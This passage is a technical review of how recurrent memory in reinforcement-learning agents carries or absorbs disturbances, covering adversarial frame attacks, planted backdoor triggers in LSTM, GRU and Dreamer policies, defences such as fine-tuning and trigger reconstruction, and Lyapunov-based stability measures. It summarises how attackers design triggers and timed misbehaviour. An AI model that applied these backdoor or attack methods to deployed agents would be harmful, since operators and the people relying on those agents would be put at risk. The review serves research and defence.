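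None of these attacks isolates one frame, but the sparsest gives a rough idea of how much a typical frame matters. It perturbs every sixth frame, which amounts to dozens per episode, and it lowered R2-Dreamer's performance by about 0.01. If each perturbed frame had caused lasting harm, the drop should have been much larger. This applies to the average frame in these four tasks. The result could be very different if an attacker chose the worst moment or if a task depended on a cue seen only once.

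### The case for "recurrent dilution"

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CIVA* that the same kind of memory hinders the attacker because it smooths out isolated, fine-grained pixel noise. As a result, they say, attacks that treat each frame separately struggle to build up an effect over a long episode. They call this *recurrent dilution*.

"Isolated" here means that the attacker computes each perturbation independently of the others. The frame-by-frame attack that the paper treats as weak still perturbs every frame from step 200 to the end of a 1,000-step episode. The claim therefore concerns uncoordinated attacks, and no experiment in the paper perturbs only one frame.

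Wang, Zhu and colleagues' own attack, CIVA, coordinates its perturbations. The attacker first records 600 perturbations that lower a DreamerV3 agent's value estimate, and finds 32 patterns that account for most of them. During the attack, it searches only combinations of these patterns, and it blends each new perturbation with the previous ones so they change smoothly. No pixel may change by more than 24 brightness levels out of 255. They tested variants of the attack on a walking robot, running five episodes for each.

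| Variant | Loss of reward |
|---|---|
| Full CIVA attack | 26.1% |
| Without smoothing over time | 26.8% |
| Any pixels, each frame separately | 12.6% |
| 32 random patterns instead of learned ones | 6.9% |

The full attack did twice as much harm as the frame-by-frame one, as the dilution idea predicts. However, removing the smoothing made the attack slightly stronger. If the memory mainly averaged away perturbations that change from frame to frame, smoother ones should have worked better. The advantage evidently came from the learned patterns. Reusing the same 32 patterns makes the perturbations somewhat consistent over time, so dilution may still play a role, but the patterns may work simply because they target features that matter to the agent.

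The frame-by-frame attack may also have altered the images less. Its images scored 0.91 against the originals on a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.71 for CIVA's. Both attacks had the same limit per pixel, but they may not have changed pixels by the same amount within it.

Which of two older attacks did more damage depended on the task. A fixed pattern added to every frame, the most consistent perturbation possible, reduced the walking robot's reward by 23.3%. An attack from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper, computed separately for each frame, reduced it by only 1.8%. In Pong, the fixed pattern reduced the score by 14.3% and the separately computed perturbations reduced it by 66.7%, second only to CIVA's 85.7%. If memory generally diluted uncoordinated perturbations, the fixed pattern should have done more damage in both tasks.

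ARB4WM's results also count against a strong version of the claim. Its value-suppression attack perturbs all pixels and computes a new perturbation for every frame, much like the variant with the 12.6% loss in CIVA's test, but it reduced R2-Dreamer to 0.442 when it covered the whole episode. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks, trained agents and perturbation limits differ, but they show that a recurrent memory doesn't by itself make such attacks weak.

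Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not run the same attacks on a memoryless agent, so it is unclear whether memory made the frame-by-frame attack weak. The attack might also have been weak because a walking robot's body can average out pushes that keep changing direction.

### One disturbance in an untrained memory

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, perturbed a single observation and tracked the resulting error through a small GRU-based model for 30 steps. One step later, the error was 2.26 times the error that a fresh perturbation of the same size caused in a model without memory. The ratio fell to 1.01 at the second step, 0.021 at the fifth and 0.0001 at the tenth, so the error was nearly gone after five steps.

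This result is weak evidence about trained agents, because the GRU had small random weights and had not been trained to remember. Lambrechts and colleagues had found that, before training, most standard networks forget every history. Parmar also tested a DreamerV3 model saved for debugging, using artificial images with a patch added to one of them. The corresponding ratio was 0.026 at the first step, 0.0005 at the fifth and 0.0002 at the tenth. The effect was small from the start, but it only halved between the fifth and tenth steps, while in the random GRU it shrank more than 150-fold. A trained memory may therefore retain a small effect of the perturbation for longer, but tests on real tasks are needed to show whether this ever changes an outcome.

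### When training makes the effect last

In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a planted trigger on Dreamer agents and on an agent with a much shorter memory. They altered trained world models so that a magenta ball in the scene would make the agent take a fixed target action. The ball appeared halfway through the episode and stayed for about 16% of it. They then measured how far the agent's actions were from the target action for an equally long period after the ball had gone.

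| Agent (average of two DMC tasks) | Distance after the ball has gone | Same period, unaltered agent |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.138 | 0.961 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.033 | 0.945 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.866 | 0.880 |

The two Dreamer agents continued the target action, while TD-MPC2, which plans from a limited window of recent observations, almost returned to normal. Huang and colleagues link this difference to TD-MPC2's limited memory of the trigger. But they had also trained the Dreamer agents to continue the action for eight steps after the ball disappeared, and TD-MPC2 for only two, so the difference may not come from memory alone.

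In a task where a robot finger spins an object, DreamerV3 with that extra training stayed within 0.008 of the target action after the ball had gone. Without it, the distance was 0.80, close to the unaltered agent's 0.93, even though the trigger worked equally well while the ball was visible. Clean frames undid most of the effect of many triggered frames unless the agent had been specifically trained to keep taking the target action.

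Even then, the agent may not have remembered the ball. The extra training covered only eight steps, yet the finger kept repeating the target action for the rest of the episode. DreamerV3's memory could have sustained the action by itself. Or the action could have moved the finger into a position where the altered model had learned to repeat it, so that the observation at each step triggered the action again.

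## Planted triggers that LSTM policies remember

The magenta ball in TrojanWorld was the trigger of a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a policy during training. A backdoored policy acts normally until the trigger appears. Other researchers have planted backdoors in LSTM policies whose triggers vanish after a few steps, or even one, while the harmful behaviour continues.

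Training in these experiments rewarded the LSTM policies for acting on the trigger after it had disappeared, much as Bakker's T-maze rewarded agents for remembering a cue. Ordinary training doesn't reward an agent for retaining a stray signal, so the results show how long an LSTM can retain a brief signal, but not how long an ordinary agent does. However, one of the studies also tested the trigger on an agent without a backdoor, and two found that harmless observations could activate the backdoor behaviour.

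### One step in a grid world

In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained a policy with two LSTM layers to cross a grid from the bottom edge to a goal in the top right corner. The grid has holes at random positions, and the agent sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. In their demonstration, a coloured patch appears in the agent's view at step 12 and is gone at step 13. The agent then goes to the attacker's goal in the top left corner.

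Yang and colleagues changed what the agent saw at a single step, examined its memory afterward and measured the final failure in a closed-loop run. The harmful behaviour lasted until the episode ended. They did not count the steps, but on their largest grid, with 27 squares on each side, an agent that moves one square at a time needs at least 14 more steps after step 12 to reach the top edge.

They trained the policy on a 17-by-17 grid with 30 holes and tested it on other grids. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the agent reached the right goal, which is the attacker's if the trigger appeared and the user's otherwise.

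| Grid side and holes | Backdoored agent, trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Clean agent, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 holes | 54.9% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| 11, 11 holes | 90.6% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 19, 19 holes | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| 23, 23 holes | 99.3% | 88.5% | 99.4% |
| 27, 27 holes | 99.6% | 79.5% | 99.8% |

The agent did better on larger grids, where it has further to go, although it should have done worse if its memory of the trigger faded during the walk. Yang and colleagues suggest that on the smallest grid the memory had too little time to settle after the trigger. However, the third column shows that on the largest grids the agent often failed even without a trigger. Its near-perfect scores with the trigger there may therefore come partly from a general drift towards the attacker's goal rather than from memory alone.

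### What the memory cells did

To find where the network stored the trigger, Yang and colleagues ran a backdoored agent and a clean agent, each 350 times with the trigger and 350 times without it. They then compared the average values in the agents' memory units. Some units hardly reacted. Others jumped when the trigger appeared and soon returned to their normal range. A third group, found only in the backdoored agent, moved to a new level and stayed there for a long time.

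They then changed the values of some of these long-lasting units by hand while the agent was walking. The agent still avoided the holes but switched to the other goal, and the switch worked in both directions. This is strong evidence for the memory route, because the edit changed the agent's destination without changing what it saw. The result also suggests that the network stored the goal in a few units, separate from its ability to find a path.

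The clean agent offers rare evidence of how an ordinary LSTM policy reacts to one strange observation. It received the same patch at the same step, but its memory units reacted briefly or not at all, and it still reached the user's goal. In POPGym Arcade, one noisy frame could change an LRU agent's action 100 steps later. The results are compatible because a coloured patch is a much milder disturbance than static over a whole frame, and the networks differ. The averages could also hide lasting changes in individual runs.

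Yang and colleagues expect clean agents to sometimes need long-lasting units too, for example to complete a long U-turn out of a dead end. A disturbance that reached such a unit could then last as long as the planted trigger did.

### Observations that act as a trigger by accident

On an empty 23-by-23 grid with no trigger, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's goal in all 1,000 runs. Without holes, every run is the same, so these amount to a single failure. Between about steps 23 and 30, ordinary observations pushed the units that stored the goal out of their normal range. In another case, the trigger appeared, but the stored value suddenly dropped at about step 20 and the agent missed the attacker's goal.

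Yang and colleagues suspect that these errors happened when an input gate opened fully or a forget gate nearly closed at the wrong moment. They saw most of them in grids quite different from the training grid. The agent had learned to keep one bit of information for a long time, but not to protect it from every sequence of observations it might meet. An ordinary agent that must remember a cue could have the same weakness, even without an attacker.

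In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) later found similar errors in GRU agents. In their Colorful Memory task, an agent sees an object in its starting room, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the far end. The walls have random colours. In one version of the backdoor, a particular pattern on three wall squares in the starting room makes the agent choose the wrong object. At first, the backdoored agents often chose wrongly without the trigger, especially when the wall colours resembled it. Extra training on near-matches reduced these errors.

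This is close to the false cue in the T-maze. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the research programme that used these agents, notes that the trigger is out of view when the agent chooses, so the agent has to remember whether it saw the trigger. A footnote adds that the task depends only weakly on memory, since the agent has to update its memory just once. The task is therefore a poor general test of memory, but one lasting update is enough for a single false observation to cause a delayed failure.

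All 24 backdoored agents that Ashcraft and colleagues analysed chose the right object in clean episodes and the wrong one in triggered episodes, with success rates that round to 100%. Clean agents shown the trigger patterns chose the wrong object in only 2% to 5% of episodes. But the researchers selected the backdoored agents for perfect success, and only eight of them relied on the starting-room pattern alone. The result shows that a GRU can retain such a trigger while the agent moves down a short corridor, but not how often training produces a GRU that does. The trigger is also not strictly an observation perturbation, because the walls really are those colours and the agent may see the pattern for several steps.

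### BackdooRL and the limits of LSTM memory

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted triggers that an opponent can set off by its movements. They tested two-layer LSTM policies in four two-player games between simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants". In Run to Goal, each player tries to reach its finish line first. In You Shall Not Pass, one player blocks the other, and in Sumo each tries to make the other fall. The trigger was the opponent standing still briefly, usually at the start of the game.

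| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Ties with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, it also lowered the victim's loss rate, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most games ended in a tie.

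Wang, Javed and colleagues state that an LSTM's memory gradually decays and lasts for hundreds of steps at most, so they trained the victim to fail as quickly as possible, before its memory of the trigger faded. In a sample of 500 games, most lasted 60 to 70 steps.

They did not measure the limit of hundreds of steps, which would have required varying the time between the trigger and when the victim needed to remember it. There may be no single limit, since a value held in a stable state, as in some T-maze agents, need not fade.

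The length of the games doesn't show how long the victim remembered the trigger either. BackdooRL's trigger lasts 25 steps by default, according to *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022). If the trigger comes at the start of a game of 60 to 70 steps, 35 to 45 steps remain after it ends, and the memory may have mattered for only a few of them. A humanoid that throws itself to the ground soon after the trigger can lose the game even if its LSTM no longer retains any trace of the trigger.

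Longer triggers generally did more harm. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 27.8% of games after a trigger of 5 steps and none after a trigger of 30 steps or more. But a trigger of 100 steps is longer than most of the sampled games, so it requires hardly any memory. The short triggers are better evidence of memory, because the victim had to act on a signal that disappeared early.

Guo and colleagues followed such agents after the trigger had ended. To detect backdoors, they tried possible trigger movements, then had the opponent stay still while they recorded the victim's reward. The victim didn't react immediately, and detection worked best with 50 steps of observation. Checking only the next action would therefore have missed many of the backdoors. However, the 50 steps include the time the victim takes to stumble and fall, so they measure how long the harm took to show rather than how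 long the LSTM stored the trigger.

### Durations chosen in advance

The most direct measurement of how long a trigger's effect lasts comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They considered a permanent effect like the one in the grid world too easy to notice, so they trained a policy to misbehave for a fixed number of steps and then stop. The policy includes a two-layer LSTM and assigns incoming jobs to ten virtual machines in a simulated cloud computing service. The trigger is a pattern in the data of four to six consecutive jobs, so no single observation reveals it.

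They compared the intended duration $D$ of the harmful behaviour with the actual duration $D'$, using the score

$$1 - \frac{|D - D'|}{D}.$$

If the behaviour should last seven steps but lasts six or eight, the score is about 0.86. Average scores were between 0.93 and 1.0 for intended durations of 3, 4, 6 and 7 steps. Rewards returned to normal soon afterward.

The policy had thus learned to remember the trigger and to forget it at about the right time. How long it remembered the trigger depended on training and was not a fixed property of the LSTM. The Dreamer results in *TrojanWorld* are consistent with this.

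Yu, Liu and colleagues say an LSTM needs more units and longer training to remember for longer, so they kept the durations in their main tests to ten steps or fewer. They did not look for the duration at which the memory fails. In one further test they set the duration to 42 steps, and the attack did more damage.

Part of the damage came through the environment. When two triggers occurred close together, the second caused longer delays because the system had not yet recovered from the first. A bad assignment leaves a queue of jobs even if the policy has returned to normal, so response times alone would overstate how long the trigger stayed in the policy's memory.

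Later work applied the idea of a set duration to teams of agents. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) planted a backdoor in one member of a team playing StarCraft tasks, and report that 91.6% of attacks succeeded. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more tasks and training algorithms in *BLAST*. They point out that most such teams use recurrent networks to cope with partial observability, and that this memory lets an attacker spread a trigger over several observations. An enemy unit triggers the backdoor by moving in a certain way for a few steps, and the harmful behaviour then lasts for a period that the attacker controls.

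### Fine-tuning weakens the trigger

An obvious remedy is to *fine-tune* the policy, or train it further on normal episodes. Wang, Javed and colleagues tried this with 1,000 normal episodes per game. The victim's win rate against the trigger rose from 23.8% to 39.0% in the ants' Run to Goal, from 17.0% to 23.8% in You Shall Not Pass and from 10.9% to 22.5% in Sumo. In the humanoids' Run to Goal, it fell from 9.9% to 5.0%. Much longer training changed these win rates by no more than about one percentage point.

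They suggest that the policy keeps the harmful behaviour because normal games rarely contain the trigger. Fine-tuning can therefore improve normal play without correcting the response to the trigger. Ordinary training could likewise fail to correct a policy's response to a false observation that it never includes.

Methods that first reconstruct the trigger avoid this problem because they can train the policy to respond to it correctly. Guo and colleagues did this with the triggers they had recovered and got higher win rates than plain fine-tuning in every game they tested. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared several newer defences on three of the BackdooRL games. Their table includes their own method, also called BehaviorGuard, and SHINE, an earlier method that reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the policy.

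| Victim's win rate | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo (humanoids) | Run to Goal (ants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defence | 48.7% | 33.0% | 49.9% |
| Trigger, no defence | 18.3% | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| Trigger, plain retraining | 27.7% | 27.8% | 37.4% |
| Trigger, SHINE | 47.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| Trigger, BehaviorGuard | 47.8% | 36.6% | 49.7% |

In You Shall Not Pass, plain retraining also lowered the victim's trigger-free win rate from 48.7% to 37.3%. SHINE brought the triggered win rates close to or above normal.

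BehaviorGuard monitors the policy's action probabilities and replaces some of the actions once the probabilities have been unusual for several steps in a row. It doesn't retrain the policy, so the trigger may remain in the LSTM's memory while the defence blocks its effects. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the policy unchanged. It searches in a simulator for movements that set off the backdoor and plans safer actions when an opponent makes similar ones, which raised win rates in humanoid games from 35% to 53%. Its mathematical model treats the policy as memoryless and includes whether the backdoor has been triggered in the state of the world, so it cannot separate what the agent remembers from what has happened to its body.

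Fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor by making the policy detect the trigger less often, or the policy might detect it just as often but retain it for less time. Only the second change would shorten the persistence time, and win rates can't distinguish the two. Repeating Yang and colleagues' memory recordings before and after fine-tuning could, because the units that store the trigger would either stop reacting to it or return to normal earlier.

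## What happens when a policy's memory is disturbed directly

Yang and colleagues made an LSTM agent walk to a different goal by editing a few of its memory units. Other researchers have added noise to a policy's whole memory, wiped it, or replaced it with memory from another run. These interventions do not change the observation, so any change in behaviour has to begin in the memory. They test how well a policy recovers once its memory is wrong, but they do not establish that a corrupted observation could produce the same memory state.

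### Measuring growth and decay

The usual measure of recovery is the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose a policy runs twice from nearly identical states, and $\delta_t$ is the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* is

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}.$$

A small initial difference $\delta_0$ therefore grows or shrinks roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. A system can stretch differences in some directions and shrink them in others. The maximal exponent $\lambda$ is the rate in the direction of fastest growth, which eventually dominates.

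| Exponent | Factor per step | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.05 | 1.05 | 2.7 | 148 |
| +0.16 | 1.17 | 25 | about 9 million |

With an exponent of 0.16, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 after about 58 steps. It can't keep growing at that rate, because two runs that are already unrelated can't become much more different.

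*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls $1/\lambda$ the Lyapunov time and treats it as the horizon beyond which predictions become meaningless. For an exponent of 0.16, the Lyapunov time is only about six steps, during which a difference grows 2.7-fold. Predictions remain useful for much longer than that if the initial difference is tiny.

An experiment has to stop after some number of steps $K$, so researchers use a finite-time version:

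$$\lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+k+1}}{\delta_{t+k}} = \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}.$$

The average exponent depends only on the first and last distances, because those in between cancel out. Suppose the distance between two runs goes from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.04, 0.01 and finally 0.0025. The exponent over these four steps is −0.35, which indicates fast recovery, even though the difference had quadrupled by the second step. An agent that had to make an important decision at that step would have made it while the difference was at its largest.

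### Memories that return to a loop

Li and colleagues measured such exponents in policies with three kinds of memory: a plain recurrent network, a GRU, and Mamba, a newer state-space model. None of the policies used an LSTM. Some learned by PPO and others by evolution strategies, a method that randomly changes a network's weights and shifts them towards the changes that score better.

The tasks were mazes and Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times. It returned to the start after each attempt but kept its memory, so it could use what it had learned. In the mazes it saw only the three-by-three block of squares around itself, so it had to explore to find the goal.

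After a few attempts, the agent settles on a route, and its hidden state then repeats the same series of values on every attempt. Li and colleagues found a distance of only about 0.00001 between the hidden states at the beginning and end of such a loop. They describe the loops as *limit cycles*, closed paths that attract nearby states.

A comparison of pairs of nearly identical runs over 1,000 steps tested whether the loops attract nearby runs. The exponents were mostly negative (the runs converged) for trained networks and positive (the runs diverged) for networks with random weights. These results cover a GRU in the mazes and both a GRU and Mamba in the game Jumper. The distance between runs includes both memory and environment, so the exponents show that the two recover together but don't isolate the memory's contribution.

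In a separate test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state at a single step without changing the environment. In the mazes and most of the games, the hidden state strayed briefly and then returned to the same loop. In Bossfight and Bigfish, it often took much longer to return, and on some levels it returned only partially.

Li and colleagues suggest that these two games lack the short, repeating pattern of observations that restores a disturbed memory. Enemies, projectiles and fish move outside the agent's control, and the agent must react to them from moment to moment to play well. Most real driving is probably closer to Bossfight in this respect than to a maze that the agent has already solved several times.

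The evidence for recovery consists of plots of the memory's path, without a count of the steps to recovery or a measure of any lost reward. The plots show only the few directions in which the undisturbed memory varies most, so a lasting difference in another direction might not appear. The reported exponents don't include Bossfight or Bigfish, where recovery was slowest.

Li and colleagues also checked 50 points on one GRU maze agent's loop to see whether differences in its memory would shrink without new observations. The memory passed at every point, but the check treats memory as changing continuously. The network updates in steps, and a difference that each update multiplied by −2 would pass the check even though it doubled in size each time.

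### Stable memories with the wrong actions

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much a policy's behavior can depend on its initial hidden state. They started a GRU policy from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the same recorded loop of observations for 1,000 steps each time. Many of the hidden states settled into stable loops, but most of those loops produced the wrong actions. They call these loops "ghost orbits" because an agent that took those actions would not have received those observations.

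The GRU's behavior still depended on its initial memory after 1,000 steps of identical input, much longer than the 100 steps over which one noisy frame affected an LRU agent in POPGym Arcade. However, the initial memories were random numbers, and about a third of those numbers were outside the range from −1 to 1, where a GRU's values stay if it starts with an empty memory. A corrupted observation might never produce such a state.

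The experiment was also an open-loop replay. In a closed-loop run, the wrong actions would bring new observations, which might push the memory out of the ghost orbit. Li and colleagues expect the agent to leave the orbit at once. It might then find the right route again or fail before it does.

### Replacing a memory with a better one

If the contents of memory control behaviour, a good memory should help an agent as much as a bad one hurts it. Li and colleagues tested this with a GRU agent in the mazes. The agent typically needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on its route when it started with an empty memory, but only about 50 when they inserted a hidden state from a run that had already settled.

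They then identified the directions in the hidden state that corresponded most closely to the shape of the agent's path. The agent still needed about 50 steps when they kept the inserted values in those directions and randomized everything else, but about 250 again when they randomized only those directions.

This is strong evidence that the memory contents cause the behaviour. It also means that the size of a disturbance is a poor predictor of its harm. This agent could lose most of its hidden state without visible harm, while a change to a few directions set it back about 200 steps. An exponent based on overall distance doesn't distinguish between these disturbances.

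An earlier experiment transferred memories between LSTM agents. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that sensed only their own movement to reach a given point in a simulated house. The agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes, but their paths were indirect. Their average efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means reaching the goal by the shortest path in every episode.

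A second agent, trained to use such memories, started with the first agent's final memory and made the same journey with 85.0% efficiency. Part of the gain over the first agent came from the second agent's own training, because it did better even with an empty memory. The transferred memory accounted for about 13 percentage points.

Wijmans and colleagues also limited how many past observations the memory could draw on. Performance improved as the limit increased to about 1,000 steps, then stopped improving, so these LSTM agents evidently use information hundreds of steps old. The researchers did not insert false information, but an error in the same part of the memory could plausibly last as long.

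The effect of a memory error also depends on its timing. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) measured how shrinking an LSTM agent's cell state by 1% immediately changed its action probabilities. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The researchers caution that the agents might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, not just one in memory.

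### An empty memory and a wrong one

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* provides the clearest timing of an LSTM policy's recovery. OpenAI trained the policy to control a robot hand, which had to flip a cube 50 times in each of 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and the time per flip gradually fell to about 4 seconds as information about the cube and the hand accumulated in the policy's memory.

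The researchers wiped the policy's memory after the 10th flip and again after the 30th. Each time, the next flip took much longer, though not as long as the first flip of the trial, and later flips sped up again. The hand hardly ever failed after a wipe, probably because the cube was already in a good position. The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips, but the researchers measured the failure rate separately, so the low rate isn't due to leaving out failed trials.

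They also trained a small network to estimate the cube's size from the policy's memory. The memory gained about 0.9 bits of information about the size in the first roughly 60 steps of a run, which took under five seconds. It therefore gains much of the size information it will eventually hold within about one flip, which is consistent with the hand's quick recovery after a memory wipe.

However, a wiped memory is an unusually easy fault to recover from, because every trial begins with an empty memory and the policy has been trained to act from that state. A corrupted observation leaves the memory full but partly false, and the policy may never have learned to correct it.

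Another test in the same experiments comes closer to that situation. The researchers changed the simulated physics mid-trial but left the memory intact, so it described conditions that no longer applied. The hand failed more often than after a memory wipe. The researchers suspect that the policy kept choosing actions suited to the old physics. But the change in physics could also have made the task harder at that moment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outdated memory.

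In a third test, the researchers disabled one of the hand's joints partway through. The policy adapted but never performed quite as well as one that had worked with a broken joint from the start. They suggest that the memory may have "locked in" earlier information, or that the other policy had more time to adjust.

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) compares the effects of false and missing memories more directly. The robot policies in the study keep a bank of past observations instead of an LSTM or GRU state. In one task, the robot picks up a block from one of several trays and later has to return it to the same tray. The trays are empty by then, so the robot can identify the right one only from memory.

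Researchers replaced a robot's memory mid-task with one from a run that began at a different tray. Neither of two policies succeeded in any of 48 attempts, and the robot headed for the tray in the false memory every time. When the researchers reconstructed the robot's own history as a control, the policies succeeded in 48 and 47 of 48 attempts. In a related test, one of these policies still succeeded in 11 of 48 attempts after the researchers emptied its memory bank. A coherent false memory was thus more harmful than no memory, as it was for the constructed agent that turned the wrong way in the T-maze.

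### Small physical changes that grow

In 2024, Young and Pugeault reached a much less reassuring conclusion about recovery than Li and colleagues. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks with DreamerV3 and with SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms that here produced policies without memory. They then shifted the physical state by 0.0001 and measured exponents over 1,000 steps. Every tenth step they reset the size of the difference between the runs, which would otherwise stop growing once the runs had become completely different.

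In three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the SAC and TD3 agents had negative exponents and the DreamerV3 agents had positive ones. In the four tasks with walking and running robots, all three algorithms produced positive exponents, and the reward also became unpredictable. For one walking agent, changing only the size of the initial shift could turn a high total reward into a low one.

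Young and Pugeault disturbed the body rather than the observation, but they conclude that a single noisy observation can have a dramatic long-term effect. A noisy observation can move the body only by changing an action. In a memoryless policy that controls joints continuously, almost any change in the observation alters the action slightly, which moves the body slightly. The disturbed and undisturbed runs can then separate just as they do after a tiny push.

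Their result suggests that, through the environment route, even a tiny error can eventually change the whole course of an episode. It provides little evidence about the memory route, because the SAC and TD3 agents have no memory to disturb and the exponents for DreamerV3 describe only how the physical states separate.

Separation doesn't always mean failure, either. The pole-balancing DreamerV3 agent had a positive exponent but still scored 979 out of 1,000. The pole and cart kept moving within a region that earned high rewards, and their exact positions at a given step didn't matter. Similarly, two walking robots can fall out of step with each other while both walk well.

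### Training for stability

To make DreamerV3 more stable, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to its training. From the current situation, the agent's recurrent state-space model imagines three possible futures, which differ because the model is partly random. The penalty is the variance between them, summed over the imagined steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t)+\mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big],$$

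where $S_t$ contains the predicted physical states and $H_t$ the deterministic parts of the memory. The policy thus learns to prefer actions after which both the body and the memory are predictable. The table gives the results for ordinary runs, and the last column adds the effect of the penalty when random noise altered every observation.

| Task | Exponent without → with penalty | Return without → with penalty | Return under noise |
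|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033 → −0.028 | 870 → 881 | not reported |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 → 0.023 | 979 → 971 | improved |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 → 0.024 | 781 → 866 | improved |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 → 0.065 | 973 → 962 | similar |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 → 0.141 | 949 → 951 | improved |
| Walker Run | 0.135 → 0.111 | 646 → 698 | improved |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 → 0.028 | 738 → 675 | similar |

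The penalty lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks, but the exponent became negative in only one. In Walker Stand, where the exponent fell most, a difference of 0.0001 would take about 141 steps to grow to 1, instead of 55. In Walker Walk, the time would increase only from 57 steps to 66.

The improvements under noise don't match the changes in the exponent. The exponent fell most on Walker Stand, but agents there gained no reward under noise, while on Cartpole Swingup they gained reward even though the exponent rose. With only three trained agents per task, some of this mismatch may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat a lower exponent as proof that an agent copes better with bad observations. Young and Pugeault also did not test the penalty against a single bad observation.

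Young and Pugeault's later method, presented in *GIFT* (2026), works with policies that have finished ordinary training. It records 128 runs of a policy, selects the one with the highest reward, and trains the policy further to follow it. For SAC, this reduced the exponents by about a factor of ten or more in most tasks, such as from 0.192 to 0.003 in Humanoid Walk. For PPO, the effect was smaller and less consistent, and the exponent rose slightly in one of the six tasks.

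In the humanoid tasks, the extra training also raised SAC's average reward by 9%, because the unstable robots had often fallen over. But a policy with a low exponent can still perform very badly. Before the extra training, PPO's humanoid walker had an exponent of 0.012 and scored 28 points, while SAC's had an exponent of 0.192 and scored 920. A robot lying on the ground may be stable because it has few ways to move. Young and Pugeault also warn that the method may work less well under partial observability, which is where agents most need a memory.

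### Why recovery on average does not rule out failure

An agent with a negative exponent can still fail after one bad observation, because the exponent describes only infinitesimal disturbances. A real disturbance may be large enough to push the memory out of the region from which it would recover. Li and colleagues prove that a memory driven by a repeating series of observations returns to its loop, but their proof covers only a memory that stays inside a region where every update brings nearby states closer together.

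The two-valued cell from the T-maze section, $c_t = \tanh(2c_{t-1})$, illustrates the problem. Its exponent is about −1.8 at both stable values, so if a disturbance pushes the cell across zero, the false memory is exactly as stable as the true one. An experimenter who measured only the exponent would not detect the error.

Lambrechts and colleagues found that trained LSTM and GRU networks can have several stable states. They define a stable state's *basin of attraction* as the set of starting points that lead to it under a given input. Because the basins depend on the input, they can change as the agent's observations change. A disturbance that would fade in one part of a task might therefore move the memory to a different stable state in another.

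A policy's memory can recover from a disturbance too late to prevent failure. Suppose a disturbance affects the action only while it is larger than some threshold, and it starts at 20 times that size. With an exponent of −0.05, it takes $\ln 20 / 0.05$, or about 60 steps, to fall below the threshold. A robot that falls over after 30 steps has still failed, even though the disturbance would have stopped affecting its actions about 30 steps later. A larger initial disturbance would affect the action for longer.

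The robot hand may have had failures of this kind. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after it had struggled with one face for a while. They suspect its memory had by then "forgotten" how the cube behaves during a flip. It could regain that information within seconds, but not after the cube had fallen. They did not measure how often this happened.

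A memory can also recover almost completely and still lack the one item that matters. One policy that Zhang, Xiang and Chen tested stores 30 recent observations and a single older one, the *anchor*. In a task where the robot has to swap two identical blocks, they erased the whole memory and let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands. By then, new observations had refilled the recent part of the memory, but the anchor was wrong.

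The robot succeeded in 6 of 36 episodes when its disturbed memory was left unrepaired, compared with 26 when nothing disturbed its memory. Restoring only the original anchor raised successes to 20. This made the memory bank identical to one rebuilt from everything the robot had observed, so the remaining gap most likely came from what the robot had done while its memory was wrong.

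## What published robustness tests check and what would catch a delayed failure

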